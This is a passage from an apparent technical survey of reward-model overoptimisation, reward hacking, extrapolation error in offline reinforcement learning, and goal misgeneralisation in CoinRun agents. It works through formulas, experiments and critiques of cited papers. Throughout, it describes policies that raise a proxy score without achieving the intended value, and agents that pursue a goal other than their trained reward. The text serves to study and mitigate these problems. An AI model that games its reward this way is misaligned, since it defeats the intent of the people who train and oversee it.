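The fraction here is one half, so the highest-scoring response is worth about 2.29 and overvalued by the same amount, although the average error over all 1,000 responses is zero. Selection still helps, since a random response is worth 0 on average. But the best response in the batch is worth 3.24 on average, and it usually doesn't get the highest score.

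Choosing the highest-scoring response does more damage when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 responses are familiar and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the other 100 are unfamiliar and have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The true values have the same distribution in both groups. The highest-scoring familiar response scores about 3.6 and has a true value of about 2.9. The highest-scoring unfamiliar one scores about 5.6 and has a true value of about 1.1, but it is nearly always chosen. Choosing the highest score therefore turns unreliable values, in the sense of the first section, into a bias towards unfamiliar responses.

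Best-of-n also moves the policy away from where it started, and the KL divergence has a simple formula. Let q be the share of the base policy's responses that score below a given response. For a random response, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n has density n × q^(n−1), so this is also how many times more probable the response is under best-of-n than under the base policy. The average of ln q over the winners is −1/n, which gives

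KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

if ties are rare. For n = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91. Multiplying n by ten adds only about 2.3, so best-of-n stays fairly close to the base policy even when n is large.

### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution but much more likely under a heavy-tailed one. The error X is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t.

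Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error in a proxy score is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then responses chosen for a very high proxy score are worth no more on average than random ones.

For example, the error could instead follow Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, whose tail probability shrinks in proportion to 1/x³. Its variance is 3, so the table compares it with a normal error of the same variance. The figures for the heavy tail are approximate.

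| Error | Responses | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| Normal | 1,000,000 | 9.7 | 2.4 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000 | 14 | 0.35 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000,000 | 140 | 0.03 |

When the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, the highest-scoring response is nearly always one whose score contains a huge error, so the score is almost no guide to the response's true value. Drawing more samples makes the result worse because some of them have even larger errors.

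A KL penalty does not always prevent this. Suppose the base policy writes a response scoring above t with probability 1/t³, so scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. A tuned policy that writes such responses once in a thousand attempts raises its average score by more than 1 point, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. If it instead writes responses scoring above 100,000 once in a thousand attempts, it gains more than 100 points with a divergence of about 0.027. If the base policy's scores had a light tail, with probability e^(−t) of exceeding t, the two divergences would be about 1 and 100. So if true value is light-tailed, a policy with a divergence as small as 0.013 or 0.027 can have an average true value barely higher than the base policy's, and almost all of its extra reward is error.

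The result is more encouraging for light-tailed errors that are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value has no upper limit, it then grows without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed. But independence is a strong assumption. In one of their examples, true value is standard normal, and the score has an error of variance 4 for responses worth between −1 and 1 and no error for the rest. The error averages zero at every true value, yet the highest scores all come from the mediocre group. (They give the winner's true value in the limit as 0. It should be 1, because a high score still favours the better responses within that group.)

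They then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for random tokens were close to normally distributed, as were the larger model's scores for text written by a chatbot. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chatbot would almost never write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35, more than twice that of best-of-1,000, and would raise the average score by only about 0.02.

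These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but they can't prove it. Thousands of samples provide little evidence about one-in-a-billion responses, and a stronger search might find higher scores.

### A reward model in place of the judges

Measuring overoptimisation, the point where a higher proxy score starts to reduce true value, requires many judgements of true value, which are expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, instead used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true values. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score.

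The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the initial policy's score set to 0, the two fitted curves are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where the policy is 1.25 points better than at the start. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 and an n of about 1,400. The gain falls to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples to reach.

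Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still fitted well. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The formula for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly in line with its logarithm. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for all sizes while β fell. More data also helped, though the coefficients followed no clean rule. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Repetition was no substitute for new data: four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, compared with 0.686 for one pass and 0.655 for one pass over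 8,000 comparisons. (Guessing gives 0.693.)

A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion one because it started with a higher gold score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

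One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter proxy choosing the answer.

| Responses sampled | Subject of the chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer, "a sponge", no longer scores highest once the sample is large enough to include answers that the proxy overrates. But the gold model also makes errors, since it too scores "a pothole" above "a sponge". The experiment measures only how much one reward model differs from another, and real people's judgments could differ from both.

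### Why the gold score falls

Independent normal errors can't explain the fall in true value, because in the formula for E[V | U = u], expected true value always rises with the proxy score, just more slowly. Independent heavy-tailed errors could make average true value rise and then fall, but only back to the level of a random response. The fitted best-of-n curve eventually drops below that level.

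Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues likewise conclude that the proxy's error and the true value are probably dependent, because the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. On this view, the features that the proxy overvalues also make a response worse. This explanation is plausible, but neither paper identifies the features responsible in these experiments.

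Training a policy directly on comparisons has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO. The paper used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with larger models to find the missing rule for data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

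√( min( ln M, K ) )

As in the first example above, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and if the true values are independent, the data give no information about any others. The best a policy can do is pick the best of these responses, and the highest of 2M normal draws grows roughly as √(2 ln 2M). Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The KL limit should double along with ln M, because a tighter limit wastes data and a looser one risks overoptimisation.

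In the experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in M. The theory behind it is less convincing, because the independence assumption rules out generalisation from the compared responses to similar ones. The good fit suggests that such generalisation doesn't change the form of the rule in this range, but it might change the constants a lot.

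### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble of reward models reduces the errors that its members don't share. In the first example, the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses is worth 3.24/√(1 + e), where e is the variance of the error. With one model, e is 1 and that response is worth 2.29. Averaging four models with independent errors reduces e to 0.25 and raises the value to 2.90. If half of each model's error variance is common to all four, e is 0.625 and the value is 2.54. Even an unlimited number of such models would raise it only to 2.65.

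Reward models that start from the same language model probably share many errors, as explained in the earlier section on disagreement between copies. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, cite earlier experiments in which ensembles of reward models reduced but did not eliminate reward hacking (raising the learned score without achieving what it was meant to measure). They also note that training several reward models is expensive.

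Besides averaging the models' scores, a developer can lower a score when the models disagree about it. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, did this with an ensemble of value functions and reported up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking. This is weak evidence that the method works for language models, because the experiments used grid worlds and simulated robots with artificial annotators. The method also depends on large errors coming with high uncertainty, which is not the case when the models make the same mistake.

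### Penalising responses that look strange

Yu and colleagues' method, which they call caution, needs only one reward model. They train a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's hidden state at one layer, using ordinary responses by the policy. Its predictions are accurate for responses like these and worse for strange ones. The squared prediction error, multiplied by a constant, is then subtracted from the score:

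adjusted score = r(x, y) − λ × (prediction error)²

This applies pessimism to each response separately. In the example with 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar responses, subtracting just over 2 points from the score of each unfamiliar response would usually be enough for a familiar one to score highest.

They tested the method with Llama 3.2 3B as the policy and an OpenAssistant reward model. The predictor learned only from responses to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. MATH-500 has harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard has a variety of other difficult tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy reached at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512 samples.

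| Selection by | GSM8K (in domain) | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. But ignoring the reward model and using the penalty alone, which means picking the most typical response, did nearly as well there as combining the two, and it worked best on the two harder sets. The results are therefore good evidence that strange responses are often bad, but weaker evidence that the penalty makes a reward model's scores usable on unfamiliar tasks.

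Some of the improvement may also come from formatting. Yu and colleagues describe a long, wrong solution that the reward model ranked first of 1,000 and the adjusted score ranked 996th. The solution also lacked the required marker before the final answer, so the predictor may have reacted to the missing marker rather than the faulty reasoning.

Larger predictors matched the reward model's hidden states more closely but gave lower accuracy, because they also predicted the hidden states of strange responses well. Replacing the reward model's hidden states with those of a random network lowered the best accuracy at 512 samples from 81.0% to 74.9%. Features irrelevant to the task are apparently poor at identifying responses that are strange in a way that matters.

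Penalizing strange responses also unavoidably means that the method will often reject brilliant and original solutions, because they are atypical too. The conservative reward models discussed earlier have the same drawback.

### Conservative training before online training

Another cautious approach is to keep the policy close to a trusted one. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that this can backfire. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on stored comparisons, with β set to 0.31, 1.00 or 2.38. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They then trained each version online, rewarding its own new responses with the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. They used accuracy on GSM8K as the true reward.

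Their measure of reward hacking compares how the two rewards have changed since the start of online training:

gap(t) = proxy(t) / |proxy(0)| − true(t) / |true(0)|

The gap totaled 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 in order of increasing β, counting only the training steps where it was positive. The most conservative policy therefore did worst, and the reward models also disagreed more about its responses.

The evidence for this result is weak. Three values can fall in six orders, so this one would occur one time in six by chance. The gap was also negative for most of training, which means true reward had usually grown by a larger factor than the proxy. For the lowest β it reached about −3 million, probably because accuracy in the first batch was zero or close to it and the formula divides by that number. The totals leave out these negative values, so they are a poor measure of how much harm online training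 did.

The proposed mechanism also has problems. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a large β makes the policy's responses less varied, which pushes them away from the reward models' training data. But the three policies had nearly the same entropy (a measure of how varied their outputs are) before online training, and the most conservative one's responses were closest to the reward models' training data. The paper's proof also shows entropy rising with β, the opposite of the claim. The KL penalty during online training grew with β as well, so its effect can't be separated from that of the earlier training.

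Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only three settings and one family of models. A better test would repeat training several times in each setting, use the same online penalty throughout, and compare accuracy directly at equal proxy scores. For now, the study mainly shows that staying close to a starting policy does not guarantee reliable rewards. The reward models were trained on general chat but scored mathematics, so even the starting policy's responses may have been unlike their training data.

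### Whether some strange response will always win

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens. Even if a reward model greatly overrated only one in 10^100 of them, that would leave 10^400 overrated responses. This is the basis of an argument that a sufficiently powerful optimiser will always find something that scores too high. Similarly, adjusting an image to maximise a classifier's score for "dog" tends to produce a strange pattern instead of a dog. Detecting strange inputs would help, but a detector is also a learned model, so an optimiser could search for inputs that fool it.

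A reward model doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, as long as its highest-scoring responses are good, and better models may generalise well enough to meet that condition. An overrated response also does no harm if the policy never finds it. The sequence that Kwa and colleagues found was so improbable that no realistic amount of sampling would have produced it. Developers can also collect new comparisons on whatever the policy starts to write. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that training in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd ln k to the final gold score. Collecting new comparisons works only if the bad responses appear in training before they can do serious damage, and a policy that plans ahead might find a harmful high-scoring action without trying it first.

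The two positions imply different results for larger reward models. If the number of strange inputs determines the outcome, a larger model should increase the amount of optimisation needed to reach the peak of true value but never remove the peak, and a strong enough search should still find nonsense with top scores. If generalisation is good enough, the peak should move beyond any amount of optimisation that developers use, and the highest-scoring responses should increasingly be good ones.

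Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies suffer less overoptimisation, which fits both predictions. Yu and colleagues found that performance peaked within 512 samples for each reward model they plotted on GSM8K, including two released in 2025, but those two had at most about a billion parameters. A more decisive experiment would run the same strong search against reward models of many sizes and have people judge the highest-scoring responses. If the share of bad responses among them stayed high as the models grew, that would support the pessimistic argument. If it fell steadily towards zero, that would support the reply.

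## Values of actions never tried in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed record of past actions and their results. A hospital, for example, may have years of treatment records but can't let a learning algorithm experiment on patients. An agent that can act while it learns will eventually try an action it overrates, get a poor result and lower its estimate. An offline learner can't try anything, so its mistaken estimates of untried actions can last throughout training.

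Each entry in the record contains a situation s, the action a taken there, the reward r and the next situation s′. The behaviour policy is whatever chose those actions, such as a doctor, a program or an earlier agent.

### The Bellman update

A Q-function predicts the total future reward after an action, but an entry contains the reward for only one step. Q-learning fills in the rest with the network's own estimate for the next situation. The target for Q(s, a) is

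y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. Training then moves Q(s, a) towards y. This is the Bellman update.

Suppose a doctor gave drug A, the patient improved by 1 point, and doctors have only given drug B in the situation that followed. The network values drug B at 4 and drug C, which nobody has given in that situation, at 7. With γ = 0.9, the target for drug A is 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3. Using drug B's value instead would give 4.6, so a guess about an untried drug has raised the value of a drug that is in the record. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the error then spreads backwards, because drug A's value enters the targets for earlier treatments.

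### How an error feeds back

In the simplest case, a single situation repeats for ever and no action earns any reward, so every true value is 0. The record contains only one action. Suppose the discount is 0.99 and the network always puts an unseen action 0.1 above the seen one. The maximum then always picks the unseen action, and the target for the seen action is

0.99 × ( Q(seen) + 0.1 )

If Q(seen) starts at 0 and is set to its target at each update, it rises to 0.099, then 0.197, then 0.294, and reaches 6.3 after 100 updates. It stops rising only when it equals its target, at 0.099 / 0.01 = 9.9. An error of 0.1 in the value of the untried action therefore produces an error of 9.9 in the value of the recorded action.

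The outcome depends on the discount and on how the unseen estimate moves when the seen one changes:

| Estimate of the unseen action | Discount | Final value of the seen action |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.099 |
| Always 0.1 above the seen action | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Always 0.1 above the seen action | 0.99 | 9.9 |
| Always 2% above the seen action, starting above 0 | 0.99 | Grows without limit |

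The first row describes a learner that stores each value separately in a table. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that an unseen action keeps its random starting value, and taking the maximum selects that action if the value happens to be high. The error is arbitrary, but it stays small. In a network, the estimate and its target share weights, so as the estimate rises toward the target, the target usually rises too.

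A reward model's training labels come from judges, so its errors never become targets for other responses. If it scores an unfamiliar response 0.1 too high, the error can lead a policy to favor that response, but it doesn't change the labels.

### Extrapolation error

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, gave this problem its name. Extrapolation error is the error that enters a value estimate when the update uses actions that are missing from the record or rare in it. They demonstrated it with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains a policy network to find the highest-valued action. An offline agent learned from each of three records:

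- a million steps from another DDPG agent in training, with a lot of random noise added to its actions to make them varied;
- the steps of a second agent that was learning at the same time from the same data, and was the only one of the two to act;
- a million steps by a trained expert.

The offline agent always did much worse than the agent that produced the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. When trained on the expert's data, it soon preferred actions the expert never took, and it failed to learn the task.

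In the most informative experiment, two agents learned simultaneously from the same data with the same algorithm, but only one of them chose the actions. That agent performed much better in every trial. Poor data can't explain the gap, since the acting agent learned well from it. However, the acting agent kept generating data about whichever actions it currently overrated.

Fujimoto and colleagues note that extrapolation error need not be positive on average. Taking the maximum over actions turns it into an overestimate through the optimiser's curse. Such overestimates can help an online agent by encouraging exploration. But according to *A Tutorial* (2025), a guide to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, they can also make the agent's weights explode and leave its network less able to learn.

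The remedy was to take the maximum only over recorded actions. In the example of the repeating situation, this leaves Q(seen) = 0.99 × Q(seen), whose only solution is the true value, 0. For environments without randomness, Fujimoto and colleagues proved that this rule finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions, if the record doesn't break off mid-episode. That policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy from any recorded situation.

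A robot's joint forces can take any value in a range, so the dataset seldom contains two actions from exactly the same situation. The practical method, BCQ, therefore trains a second network to propose actions like those in the dataset, adjusts each slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ imitates the dataset if it gets one proposal and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning if both are unlimited. It matched or beat the behaviour policy in all the Hopper tests, and its value estimates were stable. It also did much better than an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. Simple imitation still did better than BCQ when the data came from an expert without this randomness.

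*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), a follow-up on Atari games, found that the algorithms with the best results also had stable value estimates. A version of BCQ for games did best.

### Conservative Q-learning

BCQ limits which actions the policy can consider. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lowered the values of unfamiliar actions instead. Their method, CQL, adds a term to the usual loss:

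α × ( average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions ) + ½ × average of ( Q(s, a) − y )²

The added term lowers the value of actions that the policy favours and raises the value of actions in the record. The effect is easy to calculate for a table of values. If the policy takes action a with probability π(a) and the record contains it with frequency b(a), setting the derivative with respect to Q(a) to zero gives

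α( π(a) − b(a) ) + b(a)( Q(a) − y ) = 0, and so Q(a) = y − α( π(a)/b(a) − 1 )

Suppose α is 0.1 and the policy chooses evenly between two actions, one of which makes up 5% of the record and the other 95%. The rare action's value falls by 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, and the common one's rises by about 0.05. The average value over the policy's choices falls by about 0.43. This average always falls unless the policy matches the record exactly.

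Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is no higher than its true value. This guarantee applies to the average over the policy's actions, so the values of individual actions can still be too high. The proof also assumes that every action occurs at least occasionally in every recorded situation, so strictly it covers rare actions but not untried ones. For an action with b(a) = 0, the squared error disappears from the equation and the added term can lower the value without limit. The version used in most of the experiments replaces the policy's average with a smooth maximum, ln Σ exp Q(a), which lowers the highest values most and low ones hardly at all.

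The table checks the guarantee by comparing predicted values with the rewards that the trained Hopper policies actually earned. Each entry is the predicted value minus the true value. BEAR is an earlier method that keeps the policy's actions close to those in the recorded data.

| Source of the data | CQL | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert policies | −43 | 3.7 million | 24,000 | 66 |
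| Mixed policies | −11 | 15 million | 2,500 | 1,400 |
| Medium policy | −7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4 |

Taking the lowest of several networks' estimates is a common form of pessimism, but here the values were still thousands of points too high even with 20 networks. As with ensembles of reward models, taking the minimum doesn't remove errors that all the networks share.

CQL also produced better policies, especially from mixed data. On records of a walking robot controlled partly by a random policy and partly by an expert, it scored 91, on a scale where an expert gets about 100. The best of the five other methods scored 2.7. With 1% of the usual data on the Atari game Q*bert, it scored 14,012 compared with 384. With records from a single policy the advantage was small or absent, and with 10% of the Atari data CQL did worse than the best alternative on two of five games. (One comparison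 is doubtful, because all five other methods have identical scores on two different walking datasets, which looks like a copying error.)

### When estimates diverge

BCQ and CQL are the historical starting points. Later research looked more closely at the network itself, because the Bellman update only sometimes makes values diverge. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) worked out when this divergence happens.

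If a training step raises the estimate for one entry in the record by 1 and the estimate for the highest-valued next action by k, the target rises by γk. The estimate catches up with its target if γk is below 1, but if γk is above 1, the target rises faster than the estimate and the gap grows with every step. In the example, an unseen action whose estimate is always 0.1 higher has k = 1, so γk is 0.99 and the value settles at 9.9. An unseen action whose estimate is always 2% higher has k = 1.02, so γk is 1.0098 and the value diverges.

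For a whole dataset, k becomes a matrix of such influences, and the test is whether the largest eigenvalue of a related matrix is positive. Yue and colleagues varied the discount and found that a positive eigenvalue identified the runs in which estimates eventually passed a million. In one run, they used steps 450 to 500 to correctly predict that the network would break down at step 605. This is strong evidence for the mechanism. But the theory leaves out the slowly updated copy of the network that most algorithms use to calculate targets. It also assumes that the preferred actions stop changing, and it is still unclear why they did so in the experiments.

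Those preferred actions were always at the edge of the permitted range, such as maximum force on a joint. This is probably because the outputs of ReLU networks grow linearly outside their data, which makes k large for extreme inputs. In a small network, an update that raised the output at a point near the centre raised the output at a distant point about 4.5 times as much. With layer normalisation, the influence shrank with distance.

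Layer normalisation helped most when data were scarce and made little difference with the full datasets. When Yue and colleagues kept a random 1% of the entries in nine datasets of simulated robot movement, value estimates diverged for every method they tested, including CQL. Adding layer normalisation raised CQL's total score from 50 to 300, or about 33 per dataset, compared with an average of over 90 for the best methods using all the data.

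*WOMBET* (2026), a method for transferring a robot's experience to new tasks, uses layer normalisation to bound its value estimates. Layer normalisation also bounds a reward model's scores. The bound depends on the size of the last layer's weights, so training can loosen it by making those weights larger.

### Errors from the network and from the update

Removing the maximum from the target can separate the two sources of error. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) did this by using the recorded next action as a′, so training never used the value of an unseen action. It then searched for the action with the highest predicted value under the trained network. The table gives the average size of the actions as a share of the largest possible size.

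| Task | Recorded actions | Highest-valued, no normalisation | Highest-valued, with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The network therefore gives higher values to extreme actions even without feedback from the update, and normalisation hardly changes this. However, extreme actions are sometimes the best ones, and the experiment does not compare the estimates with true values.

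The paper's own remedy, PARS, combines normalisation with much larger rewards, which make the network distinguish more finely between inputs. It also trains the network to give very low values to impossible actions hundreds of times beyond the permitted range, so that values slope downwards at the edge. PARS did better than earlier methods on a standard set of benchmarks. In one of the paper's illustrations, however, the true value is proportional to the distance from the centre, so it keeps rising outside the training data, and the lower predictions that PARS aims for are safer but less accurate.

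*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite experiment, which keeps the feedback but removes the unseen actions. It used a "combination lock", a chain of 256 to 4,096 situations with two actions each. The right action leads one step forward and the wrong one leads back to the start. The data covered both actions in every situation. Ordinary Q-learning still accumulated errors along the chain, and as the chain got longer, its performance fell faster than that of a version whose targets add up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate.

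Longer targets would also help in the repeating example. With 64 recorded steps in each target, Q(seen) settles at the solution of Q = 0.99⁶⁴ × (Q + 0.1), which is 0.11 instead of 9.9. The drawback is that the recorded rewards partly reflect the behaviour policy's choices, which may be poor.

The initial error in an unseen action's value comes from the network. The update then selects that error, passes it to the values of recorded actions and can amplify it. The update also compounds errors about familiar actions. When the network's errors and the update combine, the values that affect the policy are clearly too high, as the predictions for Hopper show.

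There is clear evidence that the values of unseen actions are arbitrary in a table, where they are just random starting values. The evidence is weaker for networks, because they consistently assign higher values to extreme actions, which is a bias rather than arbitrary variation. The claim that the values are coarse has only indirect support. In the PARS experiments, the network treated unseen actions much like nearby recorded ones, which explains why their values rise together. But a direct test would have to compare good and bad unseen actions, and none of these experiments did.

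### Larger networks

Bigger networks do not reliably solve the problem. Park and colleagues trained on up to a billion steps, a thousand times the usual amount, and chose tasks the data covered well. A network with 591 million parameters, 35 times larger than their standard one, improved some results but did not master the tasks and failed on the hardest. Shortening the chain of updates helped more, even with the standard network.

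A larger network can also perform worse. In one experiment in *TQL* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026), enlarging a transformer value function lowered its success rate from 46% to 6%. The transformer read each component of the situation and the action as a separate token, and the larger versions attended to only a few of them. If the ignored tokens describe the action, the network gives different actions nearly the same value, which would be coarseness in the sense of the first section. The researchers did not test this directly. When they added a loss term that kept attention spread out, the largest network did up to 43% better than the smallest.

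Online agents have similar problems. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes them to overfitting, unstable optimisation and a gradual loss of the ability to learn. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that large value networks needed both a better architecture and a training method that keeps many connections switched off.

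### The cost of pessimism

A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty from each action's estimated value, with larger penalties for more uncertain estimates, then picks the action with the highest result. If every true value lies within its penalty of the estimate, the chosen action is worth at least its lowered estimate. That lowered estimate is at least as high as the best action's, which is at most two penalties below the best action's true value. The loss is therefore at most twice the best action's penalty, however uncertain the other estimates are. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that this is why the record needs to cover only one good policy well, not every policy.

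This guarantee helps little when the data cover the best action poorly. Suppose drug A has an estimated value of 5 with a penalty of 0.5, and drug B has an estimated value of 8 with a penalty of 4. Subtracting the penalties gives 4.5 and 4, so the learner picks A even if B is truly worth 10. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a general drawback of pessimism, and the penalty on strange responses in the previous section shares it.

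Forcing a policy to stay close to its training data can make it fail the task entirely. In a large maze, Yue and colleagues varied how strongly a policy had to imitate poor demonstrations. With a weak constraint, the value estimates diverged and performance fell to zero. When the constraint was 20 times stronger, the policy never got out of the maze. Combining the weak constraint with layer normalisation gave stable values and good performance.

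Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) prove in *Generalization in offline RL* that a strong pessimistic penalty can harm generalisation less than a mild one if it respects the symmetries of the task. Suppose a robot arm has to reach targets on its left and right, and its training data contains mostly movements to the right. Subtracting 3 points from the value of every movement doesn't change which one the arm chooses, but subtracting 1 point only from movements to the left can make the arm take a longer route.

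An offline dataset usually produces an uneven penalty, because it contains more data for some directions than others. Weltevrede and colleagues suggest training the policy to act consistently on rotated copies of the data, and they report that this worked better than adding the copies to the training data. They tested this on a simulated arm whose task looks the same from every angle. Few real tasks have a symmetry this exact and this easy to identify in advance.

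## What game agents and language models choose outside their training settings

A policy outputs actions or their probabilities, so researchers have to infer its values. Its choices are evidence of those values if the test is one where the goals it might have would lead to different choices. Many training methods also fit a critic, a value function that assigns a number to each situation, though the policy may not act on that number. The network's internal features are a third source of evidence, since they show what it detects in its input.

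### A coin that always stood at the end

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test whether agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left, and the only reward comes from collecting a coin at the far right, beyond obstacles. A program generates each level from a random seed, so there is no fixed route to memorise.

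In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random place that the character could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles and got to the end, but they generally ran past the coin, and this behaviour was consistent across training seeds. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on.

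An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the displaced coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to estimate how often a policy that ignored the coin would hit it. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so the visible coin may have weakly influenced them.

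They define "pursuing a goal" more precisely by estimating how likely it is that a path came from an agent pursuing some reward rather than a device following a rule that serves no goal. In a small grid world test, one policy went to where the goal had been in training, although the goal had moved. Its path had a probability above 0.99 of coming from an agent, as did a path to the real goal. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation needs a list of possible rewards and their prior probabilities, which is hard to supply for anything more complex.

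### What the critic valued

Langosco and colleagues also tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. On average, it assigned much higher values at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

They then changed the end wall so that the character could run through it. The critic's value peaked just before the wall, where the coin stands in training. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, whereas a policy that sought the highest value would have stopped just before the wall or turned back. The policy had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

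The policy learns from the critic's estimates during training, but no training level continues beyond the end wall, so moving right and moving to the wall never conflict. The critic is therefore a poor predictor of what this policy does in a new setting.

### A confident value for the wrong feature

A small invented example shows how a critic can come to value the wall. Suppose a linear critic has one input for a nearby coin and another for the end wall. The wall fills more of the picture, so its input is 3 when present, while the coin's input is 1. In training they always appear together, just before a reward of 10. The weights then only have to satisfy

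w(coin) + 3 × w(wall) = 10

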